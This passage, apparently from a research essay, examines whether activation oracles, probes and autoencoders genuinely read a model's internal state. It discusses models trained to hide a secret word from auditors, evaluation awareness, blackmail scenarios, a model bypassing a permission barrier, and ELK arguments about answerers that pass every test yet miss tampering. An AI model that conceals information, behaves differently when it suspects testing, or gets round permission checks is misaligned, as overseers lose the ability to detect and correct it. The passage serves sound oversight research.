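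To see how both figures can be true, suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is −1 on every sycophantic reply and −3 on every other reply. The oracle prints "no" each time, so it is correct on half of a balanced set, but the difference in scores separates the two groups perfectly.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes the near-chance sycophancy result of Jakkli and colleagues largely to this problem. But both papers report an AUC, which does not depend on a threshold if it is calculated from the scores. The explanation works only if Jakkli and colleagues calculated theirs from the printed answers. Otherwise, the difference must come from something else, such as the choice of replies, of which they had only 20.

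An AUC of 0.83 also doesn't rule out text inversion. Reasoning that defends a conclusion chosen in advance may read differently from reasoning that arrives at one, even if it never mentions the user. A text-only model's AUC on the same replies would show how much of the signal is in the wording.

### Inputs on which the target model is wrong

An answerer that only reconstructs the input and reasons from it with good general knowledge will tend to give the true answer where the target model believes a false one. Testers can find such cases among a model's ordinary mistakes. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) has a suitable design, although it aims to correct false beliefs, not to test answerers. Three of its four test sets each have 100 items on which a model's belief and the truth differ, and 50 closely related items on which they agree.

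Another of its tests covers how a programming language rounds numbers that end in .5. If the language rounds them to the nearest even number, 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. A model that thinks halves always round up is wrong about 2.5 and right about 3.5. The study counts separately how often a response gives the truth, the false belief or something else. The same counts would be useful for an answerer. A sound answerer should report the false belief, and a text-inverting one will usually give the truth. Any other response suggests that the answerer is reading badly or guessing.

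There is some evidence that probes can follow beliefs in such cases. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements and applied them to answers a model produced itself. The readings seemed to track what the model believed more than whether the answer was correct, and they helped predict whether the model would take the answer back.

Li and colleagues propose a version of this test for answerers that are language models. The tester collects inputs on which the target model and the answerer, each working alone, respond differently. If the answerer switches to the target model's response when it receives the activations, it is probably using information from them.

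An activation oracle is usually a copy of its target model and shares most of its mistakes. If both have learned that halves round up, *f* and *g* agree even on the diagnostic items. The target model's printed answer is also imperfect evidence of what it represents as true, because a model may repeat a popular misconception that it represents as false.

### The same text in a different model

Fine-tuning can give the target model a belief that the answerer lacks. The tester can then run the original and fine-tuned versions on the same text. Suppose the hidden fact is *f*₀(*x*) in the original and a different value, *f*₁(*x*), in the fine-tuned version. An answerer that uses only the text gives the same answer, *g*(*x*), for both, so it gets at least one wrong in every such pair, however well it reasons.

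#### Invented people

Li and colleagues built a dataset called PersonaQA for this purpose. They trained target models on biographies of invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The answerer, which was not trained on these biographies, had to name the attributes from the target model's activations. In the first of three versions, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, they made up the names and attributes entirely.

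With Llama as the target model, the trained answerer named the right country 72% of the time in the first version and 3% in the second. In the third, it got nothing right on any attribute, including country, although the researchers had confirmed that the target model had learned the facts. When the answerer was given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its responses matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it had evidently recovered the name and guessed from it.

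Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they trained the answerer on facts from a made-up world and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. The answerer still gave the made-up world's attributes 12% to 45% of the time, although the activations could not have encoded those facts. The higher scores suggest that the answerer was reporting facts from its own training as the target model's knowledge. The lowest scores are weak evidence of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing from the list would be right at least about 10% of the time.

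Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with their activation oracles, which have broader training. The prompt was just "My name is" followed by an invented person's name, so the text gave no useful information about the person. On open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but an oracle that only recovered the name could only have guessed.

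#### Did the target model acquire the belief?

A low score is evidence against the answerer only if the fine-tuning worked. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the fine-tuned models gave the right attribute more than 80% of the time on open questions, but were near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The facts may therefore not have been available in the activations the oracle received.

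The same problem arises when researchers implant a false belief by training a model on documents from a fictional world where the belief is true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that this training sometimes fails to produce the belief, especially if it is implausible. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports, though, that Llama 3.3 70B changed its beliefs after training on such documents even when it rated many of them as obviously machine-written. Before using an implanted belief to judge an answerer, the tester needs evidence from several kinds of question that the model holds it.

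Fine-tuning on a narrow subject may also shift the model's activations in much the same way for every input. An oracle could detect that shift without reading anything about the particular input. Jakkli and colleagues raise this possibility because their oracle detected a weak "pirate" vector added to a model's activations before the model's text visibly changed. Success on a fine-tuned model would then show that the oracle had read something other than the text, but not that it could read what an ordinary model computes from a particular prompt.

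#### Oracles that fail to report a hidden word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, kept the whole text the same across several target models. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy had to keep one word secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). In the same-text condition, the user always asked for a hint about the word, and the researchers forced a neutral reply such as "I understand." They collected activations from the reply and asked an oracle for the word.

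Every copy receives identical text, so an answerer that uses only the text must give the same answers for all five and can average at most 20% over the five words. The oracle trained on the original Qwen model averaged 68% in the main setting, so it was using something that the fine-tuning had changed. It never found the word when the prompts were about unrelated topics such as arithmetic, which makes it less likely that the oracle was detecting a shift present on every input.

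Bersia and Gaintseva also trained oracles on activations from the word-hiding copies. The oracles became worse at reading the models they trained on. The table gives the average rate at which each oracle named the exact word, calculated from Bersia and Gaintseva's results for the five words. "Game only" means that all the fine-tuning data for the copies came from the game, while "mixed" means that half was ordinary conversation.

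| Source of the oracle's training activations | Same text, game only | Same text, mixed | Reply with a clue, game only | Reply with a clue, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 84% | 94% | 78% |
| Copy hiding a different word | 4% | 33% | 71% | 73% |
| Copy hiding the same word | 0.4% | 15% | 35% | 66% |

The study's main figures of 94%, 71% and 35% match the condition in which the target model gives a clue. An oracle can partly guess the word from the clue, so these figures overstate how much it reads from the model's internal state. When the text was held fixed and fine-tuning used only the game, oracles trained on any word-hiding copy failed almost completely, whichever word it hid. Oracles did even worse on their own word, which is easier to see in the mixed setting, where the rates are 33% and 15%.

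These results come from copies that give clues. Others had learned to refuse any attempt to extract the word. For those, even the oracle trained on the original model averaged only about 2% in the same-text condition after fine-tuning on the game alone. A tester who had only the refusing copies might have concluded that the oracle depends entirely on the text.

The failing oracles seem to take in the hidden word without reporting it. A probe on their activations identified the word at least 99% of the time in the same-text condition. That figure may be misleading, because the probe was trained and tested on examples from the same fine-tuned copies and could have learned to recognise the copy. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 only. On replies with clues, this raised the probability it gave to the right word to between 1.5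 and 3 times its previous level.

The blind spot also depends on the oracle rather than the target model. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one copy to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On replies with clues, the oracle trained on a leaf-hiding copy gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.011, compared with 0.069 from the oracle trained on a moon-hiding copy. For "moon", the leaf-trained oracle gave 0.239 and the moon-trained oracle gave 0.143.

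The failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word, so an auditor could not rely on uncertainty as a warning. Training the oracle on a version of the model from before it learned to hide anything would avoid the problem in this experiment. But an auditor who suspects a model of hiding something may not have such a version, or may not know which version came before the concealment.

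## How can a tester know which hidden variables an edit changed?

A tester can compare two inputs word by word but can't directly see what an edit changed inside the target model. Suppose the tester moves the photograph in the vault plan from the lens to the wall. The predictor may have ignored the photograph and predicted a clear view in both versions, so the edit failed to change the hidden variable. Or the predictor may now predict a clear view but also stop treating the masked man as a thief, which is a side effect. A failed edit counts against a sound answerer. A side effect can help an unsound answerer, such as one that reports a blocked camera whenever the predictor treats a theft as likely.

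### Edits that fail

Let *e* be the share of fact-changing edits that fail. Let *s* be the rate at which an answerer's answers change when the hidden variable moves, and *f* the rate at which they change when it does not. The tester then observes changed answers at the rate

*r* = (1 − *e*)*s* + *ef*.

With *e* = 0.3, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, this gives 0.63 + 0.015 = 0.645. An answerer with *s* = 0.645 would get the same score from edits that never failed. So a tester cannot tell from the score alone whether a good answerer was tested with unreliable edits or a mediocre one with perfect edits.

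The tester can narrow the range a little by estimating *f* from matched paraphrases that leave the fact alone. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, the failure rate *e* cannot exceed (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), which is 0.355/0.95, or about 37%. Any failure rate from 0 to 37% fits the observed score, with *s* rising from 0.645 to 1 across that range. If the tester also has a separate estimate of *e*, they can calculate the true rate *s* from *s* − *f* = (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *e*). In the example, *e* is 0.3, so the right side is 0.595/0.7 = 0.85 and *s* is 0.9.

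Social scientists make a similar correction when some participants don't take in what an experiment tells them. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) separates the average effect of a wording on everyone who reads it from the average effect of the belief on those whose belief the wording changed. To estimate the size of the second effect, researchers must measure the belief and assume that the wording affects responses only through that belief.

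A test with many failed edits is biased towards text inversion as well as noisier, because *f* differs between answerers. An answerer that works from the text changes its answer when the text implies a different fact, whether or not the edit changed the target model's hidden variable. If it does so 90% of the time, it scores 0.9 on the edits in the example, compared with 0.645 for the sound answerer.

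Failed edits are the most useful part of the test if the tester can identify them. Both answerers change 90% of their answers on edits that worked, but on failed edits the sound answerer changes only 5% of its answers, while the text-based one still changes 90%.

How often edits fail probably depends on where the tester makes them. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares ways of editing a model's written reasoning in scenarios where it may blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that researchers wrote by hand, or copied from another model or context, had almost no effect, and the model often ignored or soon overwrote them. Replacement sentences that the model itself produced on resampling had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing.

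This matters for tests like the one by Jakkli and colleagues, who edited a model's earlier reasoning to change why it was about to reconsider. But a small effect on behaviour does not prove that an edit failed to register. In the same scenarios, even replacing sentences about self-preservation with resampled ones had little effect, perhaps because the original sentences never influenced the decision.

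### Edits that change more than one variable

Philosophers who explain causation in terms of manipulation define interventions strictly, so as to exclude side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses two versions, by Judea Pearl and James Woodward. Roughly, Woodward requires an intervention on a variable *X* with respect to an outcome *Y* to change *X*, to affect *Y* only through *X*, and to be statistically independent of the other causes of *Y*. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once. In a counterfactual input test, *X* is the hidden fact and *Y* is the answer, so a side effect matters if it affects the answer without going through the hidden fact.

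Most interventions in psychology are fat-handed, because nobody can change a single belief without saying or showing something that affects other beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues give an example where no natural edit to a text would avoid this. Survey participants read about a country that is developing nuclear weapons, described as either "a democracy" or "not a democracy", and say whether they would support attacking it. An earlier draft of the paper, *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (2015), reports that the label "democracy" also made people more likely to think the country was wealthy, European, mostly Christian and white, and allied with the United States.

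The participants were reasoning sensibly. Real democracies are more likely to be in Europe than non-democracies are, so the label is evidence about the location. A synonym for "democracy" would carry the same information. If support for an attack falls, the reason may be the system of government, the alliance or the assumed location.

Language models make such inferences too. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper. They varied the prices of 40 products in 11 steps from zero to twice the regular price and changed nothing else in the prompt. When they asked the model to fill in missing details, a higher current price led it to say that it had paid more last time, that a competing product cost more and that the product had more days left until it expired.

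The simulated purchases were also implausible. In a survey of about 1,000 people, demand fell steadily as prices rose, while the model's simulated demand first rose and then fell. The comparison shows that changing one number in a prompt can change more than one of the model's assumptions, though it does not prove that the assumed details caused the error.

#### Ways to reduce side effects

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies in their surveys. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating the other details, such as the country's trade and alliances, stopped people from inferring those details and closely related ones, but not the rest. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decides the fact of interest. In one, an American and a Chinese plane fly dangerously close to each other and either collide or just miss. Since luck decides the outcome,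 people can infer little else from a collision. But such stories can be hard to believe, and many facts are hard to fit into one.

Stating more details can also distort a language model's answers. When Gui and Toubia fixed the competitor's price in the prompt, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competing product. Mentioning the competitor's price had made it matter more than it would to a real shopper. Telling the model that the price was random and what range it came from reduced the prediction error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

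A tester who studies evaluation awareness can't use that last remedy, because telling a model that somebody randomised its prompt also reveals that it is in an experiment. A chance event within the story might still work. For example, a tool could randomly return either a normal result or one with a date that reveals the test, although the model might then also treat the tool as unreliable.

A tester can sometimes tell two answerers apart even when every edit changes more than one hidden variable. Let *h* be the predictor's expectation of a blocked camera and *k* its suspicion of a theft, and suppose an answerer's score shifts by *a*Δ*h* + *b*Δ*k*. A sound answerer has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and one that reports suspected thefts has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If moving the photograph lowers *h* by 1 and *k* by 0.8, their scores fall by 1 and 0.8, which is too close to separate them in a noisy test.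 If another edit gives the man a guard's uniform and lowers *h* by 0.2 and *k* by 1, the sound answerer's score falls by 0.2 and the other's by 1.

Two fat-handed edits can therefore replace a clean one if they change the variables in different proportions. The method assumes that the influences are additive, and it requires the tester to measure both variables inside the target model to learn those proportions.

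### Manipulation checks

A manipulation check gives separate evidence of whether an edit changed the hidden variable it was meant to change. For example, if a survey describes a country as a democracy, researchers can ask participants whether they think it is one. Dafoe and colleagues recommend adding placebo tests, which ask about beliefs that should have stayed the same. A good placebo question concerns a belief that people are likely to revise after reading the edit and that could influence the outcome, but it asks about something the edited fact would not change in reality. The country's location is a good choice because participants may assume that a democracy is in Europe, but becoming a democracy does not change where a country is.

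In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) checked for both errors at once. They had found six statistical dimensions in the way people word requests for advice, such as how specific a request is and how much the writer discloses about their situation. To test their names for these dimensions, they edited prompts and compared the results with 24 criteria fixed in advance. The intended dimension had to move as predicted, no other could move further, and movement in the others had to stay within a limit. The results met 20 of the criteria, which supported five of the names and refuted the sixth.

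All six dimensions are properties of the prompt, so Baek and colleagues could measure them from the text before and after each edit. A tester can't measure a target model's beliefs this way. Asking the model about them changes its input, and using the answerer under test to check them would be circular.

#### A model that marks its own awareness

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print the sign §, and this model could provide the missing measurement for evaluation awareness. It learned to print § largely from invented documents about models that do the same.

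The marker can serve as a manipulation check for a very direct edit. In one condition, Donnelly and colleagues added the sentence "You are currently undergoing capability evaluation" to the system prompt, and in another they added a sentence denying it. The table shows the share of answers with the marker. In all three conditions, the system prompt also identifies the model as one of those with the habit.

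| Prompts | No statement | Told it is under evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| SG-Bench (judging whether an answer is safe) | 1.1% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated companies) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

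The same sentence had a very large effect on HarmBench but almost none on Agentic Misalignment, where the marker appeared in about 4 of 1,800 answers before the edit and 7 after it. A tester who had checked the edit only on HarmBench would have had no evidence that it worked in Agentic Misalignment's simulated companies.

But the low rate does not show that the edit failed. Let *b* be the share of cases in which the model believes it is in an evaluation, and *m* the chance that it prints the marker when it believes this. If it never prints the marker otherwise, the marker rate is *bm*. Because *m* cannot exceed 1, a rate of 94.3% means that *b* is at least 94.3%, while a rate of 0.4% is compatible with any *b* from 0.4% to 100%. The model may have ignored the sentence, or it may have believed it and not printed the marker. Donnelly and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation,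 because the agent tasks look very different from the benchmark-style prompts in the training data.

So a large rise in the marker is evidence that the edit took effect, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that it didn't, unless the tester knows that the habit works in that setting.

#### Is the marker a faithful check?

Even the rise on HarmBench has another possible explanation. Some of the training examples contained the same sentence that the tester adds, so the model may have learned to print the marker after that sentence without forming any belief about its situation.

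A learned response to one sentence is unlikely to be the full explanation, because it could not produce either of two results. The sentence denying an evaluation almost eliminated the marker on MMLU, where the question layout normally produces it nearly every time. Donnelly and colleagues also changed the activations without changing the prompt, by adding a direction built from pairs of phrases about evaluation and deployment. Steering towards evaluation raised the marker's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it on TruthfulQA from 99.9% to 79.1%.

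It is less clear what kind of recognition the marker tracks. When the researchers told the model that an enterprise customer was using it, the marker still appeared on 98.3% of MMLU questions. They point out that a deployed model can also be under evaluation, so the model may have believed the statement. But the result would be the same if the marker depended mainly on exam-style questions and explicit statements about evaluation.

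The researchers used 3,176 matched prompts to compare the marked version with the original model, which often comments on its situation in its reasoning. Where the original had remarked that a question looked like a test item, the marked version printed the marker in 72.4% of cases, compared with 16.5% elsewhere. Where the original had suspected that the user's purpose was to evaluate it, the rate was 10.6%, compared with 23.7% elsewhere. The second difference partly reflects the choice of prompts, since most of those suspicions arose on safety benchmarks, where the marker is generally rare.

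"Evaluation awareness" may therefore be too broad a variable for a single edit or check. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes a similar problem with total cholesterol, which combines one kind that protects against heart disease and another that promotes it. Two treatments can produce the same total through different mixtures and have opposite effects on the heart, so "change total cholesterol" is an ambiguous instruction. Similarly, lettered options and an implausible story about blackmail may both raise a model's awareness of a test while changing different things inside it. A tester would do better to name a narrower variable, such as "recognises an exam question" or "suspects the user's purpose", and check whether each edit changes it.

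The added sentence moves the marker more reliably than any other edit in the study, but it also states the hidden fact in the input. An answerer that only reconstructs the text would find the word "evaluation" there and change its answer correctly. Subtler edits avoid this problem but are more likely to leave the marker unchanged, so a manipulation check is most valuable for them.

#### How well do answerers predict the marker?

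Donnelly and colleagues tested whether probes and activation oracles could predict the marker across different prompts, not across edited pairs. They included the Jacobian Lens in the same test. It translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce, by replacing all later layers with an averaged linear approximation. They then added up the probability of words about evaluation, such as "benchmark" and "graded", and in some versions subtracted the probability of words about ordinary use.

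None of the methods consistently beat chance (0.5). The table shows how the best version of each method scored on each benchmark just before the model began to reason.

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 probes | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best of 22 Jacobian Lens readouts | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Best of 18 activation oracle readouts | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

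BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and the other two benchmarks contain harmful requests with hints of a test. On Triggers, every method performs at about chance. The BBH scores are hard to interpret because the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with a score of 0.97.

The medians also overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers picked the best version after seeing the scores. As a control, they tried 12 directions unrelated to evaluation. The 95th percentile of those scores had a median of 0.69 across the benchmarks, slightly above the best probe. When they switched off the oracle's special training and again chose the best readout, the median was 0.58, so the special training added little.

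### Measuring what an edit does to behaviour

A tester can avoid guessing what an edit did to a belief by asking whether the edit changes the model's behaviour, which can be measured. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this on a large scale with CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. They used the results to test activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, and the team includes developers of both methods.

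In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. When CHIVE renamed the inputs to "a" and "b" and left the code otherwise unchanged, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

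CHIVE works in four steps:

1. It runs the target model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target model produces 30 new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for each one.
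4. A judge model assesses how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the explanations as correct, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn the individual experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they discard claims that fall in between.

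The gap protects the labels from sampling noise. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the standard error of the change is at most about 13 points. If an edit really changed the rate by 50 points, the measured change would have to be off by 35 points, nearly three standard errors, for the claim to count as false.

This design removes the problem of failed edits, because an edit that changes nothing is an item whose answer is "no". CHIVE also has filters against side effects. A judge that doesn't know the result describes how the two prompts differ and flags edits that change several things. Another model then writes a new edit from a description of the original one, and the claim stays in the dataset only if the new edit gives the same result. Each filter keeps about 90% of the claims.

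These filters apply only to the text, however, and a clean edit to the text can still have several effects inside the model. Renaming "max" and "min" may have changed what Gemma inferred about the function's purpose, or it may have removed the trigger for a memorised phrase. The experiment shows that the names matter, but not which internal variable they changed.

#### Do tools that read activations help to predict the effects?

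Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, Claude could also call a tool that reads the target model's activations up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of labelled features. Claude could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have let it run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome.

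No tool gave better scores than the transcript alone, either for Gemma or for a second target model. The table shows the scores of Opus and two other predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where chance is again 0.5.

| Predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
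| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

More tool calls and more positions in the text did not help either. Another model tried overnight to improve the instructions for each tool, but that did not help.

The tools did influence the predictions. With Opus, each tool reversed 8% to 16% of the yes-or-no predictions, mostly to "this edit will have no effect". The natural language autoencoder lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

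In one case from an earlier run, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, and it chose the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a different tool's default setting. The autoencoder's text described famous streamers, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without that text, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

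The tools mostly described both the edited feature and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Of 479 true claims about Gemma, a judge found only 3 for which the autoencoder's text stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the predictions from the transcript raised the score by only 0.001, so nearly all of the useful information was already in the transcript.

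Nobody knows how much the score could have improved. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so even a perfect reading of the activations might not raise the score much above 0.81.

#### What does the result mean for claims about beliefs?

A tool can report a belief correctly and still fail this test. Suppose an autoencoder correctly reports that a model thinks it is being tested. To predict an edit's effect, the predictor must also know whether the edit would change that belief and whether the behaviour depends on it. The activations come from the original run and may contain neither fact.

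Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution in a summary for Anthropic. The test covers behaviour whose causes anyone with access to the model can check, while auditors mostly use these tools where no such check exists. Most of the behaviour CHIVE found was also fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. A model that writes code to deceive a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would make the representation easier to read. Auditors also tend to follow up on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in the test.

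Many claims in Anthropic's safety reports are also about what a model believed, not what would have changed its behaviour. One such claim is that a model regarded its workaround for a permission barrier as legitimate. A tool that detects such a belief could be valuable even if it cannot predict the effect of any edit.

But Karvonen and colleagues add that these claims usually imply something about behaviour. The claim about the permission barrier is reassuring only if the model would have stopped if it had thought the bypass was illegitimate. They consider the activation readings limited evidence for such conclusions and recommend experiments that change the prompt or the activations.

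Such an experiment needs an edit that changes the model's view of the bypass and nothing else that affects its decision. A sentence forbidding the bypass would probably change that view, but it could also suggest that someone is monitoring the barrier. If the model then stopped, the cause could be the rule itself or the chance of being caught.

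## What if the tester does not understand the hidden fact well enough to edit it?

Even a manipulation check needs someone to say what the edit should have changed. That is easy for a photograph in front of a lens. But a capable model might represent a kind of camera tampering that no person has thought of, and nobody could then write an edit that switches it on or off. Christiano and colleagues worked out what this means for training data, and their reasoning carries over to tests:

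1. To score an answer, the tester needs an expected answer, or at least needs to know how the answers to two inputs should relate.
2. The tester gets the expected answer by working out what the edit does to the hidden fact.
3. An answerer that can reproduce the tester's reasoning can arrive at the same expected answer.
4. Such an answerer can therefore pass every test that the tester is able to write, whether or not it reads the target model's state.
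5. On inputs that the tester cannot work out, the same answerer may be wrong, and none of the tester's tests would reveal it.

As with text inversion, writing more pairs of the same sort does not help.

### Tampering that only the operator knows about

Inside knowledge can extend what the tester understands. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool observers, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who sees the video and the list of actions thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera.

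The operator could turn this plan into a fact-changing edit by replacing the command that exploits vulnerability 9 with a harmless one. The expected answer to "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" then changes from yes to no. An answerer that copies an ordinary observer will usually say no both times and fail the test. An observer who checks three of the hundred vulnerabilities at random will find the right one only 3% of the time.

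The counterexample to this strategy is an answerer that makes the best inference it can in human terms. It checks for all hundred vulnerabilities, finds number 9 and passes. It may still miss some of the operator's tampering, but only where the predictor misses it too. The predictor can correctly forecast that the video will look normal only if it has identified the vulnerability, and an answerer that infers equally well can also identify it. When the predictor has not identified it, the direct translator also answers wrongly, so the operator's labels don't distinguish between the two answerers.

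### Tampering that nobody understands

Suppose the plan exploits an undiscovered fact about transistors to corrupt the memory of the camera's computer under conditions that look innocuous. If the predictor has learned this effect, the direct translator reports the tampering, but the answerer that reasons in human terms does not, because people have no hypothesis that covers what happened.

A tester who does not know the physics cannot deliberately write an edit that triggers this attack. They might do so by accident, but they would then expect the answer "no tampering", and the test would mark the direct translator wrong.

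AI systems might help people learn the missing physics. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this safely, such as debates between AI systems, which break a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. If these systems explained the transistor effect, a tester could write edits that use it, and an answerer limited to today's human knowledge would fail.

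Their objection is that ordinary training may discover useful patterns with much less compute than anyone would need to explain them. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds in a particular way could take far more compute to train than one that only predicts the fold. They want a method that adds only a little to the compute used to train the target model, and the assistants may not be able to explain everything the model has learned within that limit. An answerer that reasons with the assistants' best explanations would then pass every test but miss any attack those explanations don't cover.

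A tester with more money could explain more of what the model knows. Explaining one attack should also cost less than explaining everything, but the tester would have to know which attack to explain.

The table shows how four answerers would do if the target model recognises the tampering in every case.

| Tampering | Can a tester write the edit? | Copies an observer | Reasons in today's human terms | Reasons with AI explanations | Direct translator |
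|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man covers the lens | yes | right | right | right | right |
| Software vulnerability 9 | yes, as the operator | usually wrong | right | right | right |
| An effect that AI assistants can explain | yes, with their help | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| An effect that nobody can explain on the budget | no | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

### When the model's concepts do not match human ones

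Christiano and colleagues also consider a method that doesn't need explanations. Machine learning would search for the changes to people's picture of the world that produce the best predictions, and people would adopt those changes. But the picture that predicts best might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". They call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a person or model uses to describe the world.

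In the standard example of a mismatch, a person thinks in terms of solid objects and a model tracks atoms. The model's concepts can also be higher-level than the person's. For example, a model might forecast social events from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, where a model makes good predictions from structures that people would not recognise as concepts.

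In the transistor attack, the tester does not know the cause but can still ask a clear question about the camera. If the tester's concepts do not match the target model's variables, however, the tester may be unable to say what the edit should change inside the model. They can still move the photograph from the lens to the wall, but the predictor may have no variable that means "something blocks the camera". The right answer would then depend on how someone translates the predictor's variables into "blocked" and "clear". Two translations could agree on every ordinary scene but disagree on a strange one, so edits to ordinary scenes would not show which to trust.

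People might still come to understand the fact by studying the finished model and watching it make predictions. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our universe. Discovering the rules from inside might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching the code to familiar objects might take only a few. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it, but in 2021 the researchers had no general procedure for confirming that a match is correct. A tester would need one to justify the expected answers.

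### How likely is an answerer like this?

The argument shows that an answerer could pass every test and still be wrong, but not that training tends to produce such an answerer. Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for any coherent scenario, however unlikely, in which it fails. They use this strict standard because a method that works on human-level systems might stop working soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. When the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new strategies in early 2022, it received 197 proposals and published counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

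A counterexample of this kind doesn't measure how often an answerer will fail. The 2021 report calls it plausible that AI systems will think mostly in familiar concepts, but it doesn't claim enough knowledge to be confident. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

How much computation an answerer needs also affects how likely training is to produce it. An answerer that searches for a hundred vulnerabilities repeats work that the target model has already done, while the direct translator can look up the result. Some searches are also impractical, since an observer could need exponential time to recover a message that the operator encrypted. A limit on computation might therefore favour the direct translator, and Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this approach than about their earlier ones. The approach fails if the training cases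 are easy enough to infer, because human-style inference can then take less computation than direct translation, as in the Game of Life example.

One suggestion for someone who has to use a powerful model anyway is to train several answerers in different ways and treat a plan as unsafe if any of them reports tampering. If an answerer does well on cases people understand but fails on others, it has probably given the answer a person would give. An alarming report therefore deserves attention even if the other answerers disagree, unless training has rewarded alarming reports.

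*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) studies the same ambiguity in classifiers whose labelled examples always pair the fact with a surface cue. Its method learns several concepts that disagree on new inputs. A tester could use these disagreements to choose which inputs to investigate, but someone would still have to decide which answer was right.

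### Expected answers that the tester does not have to work out

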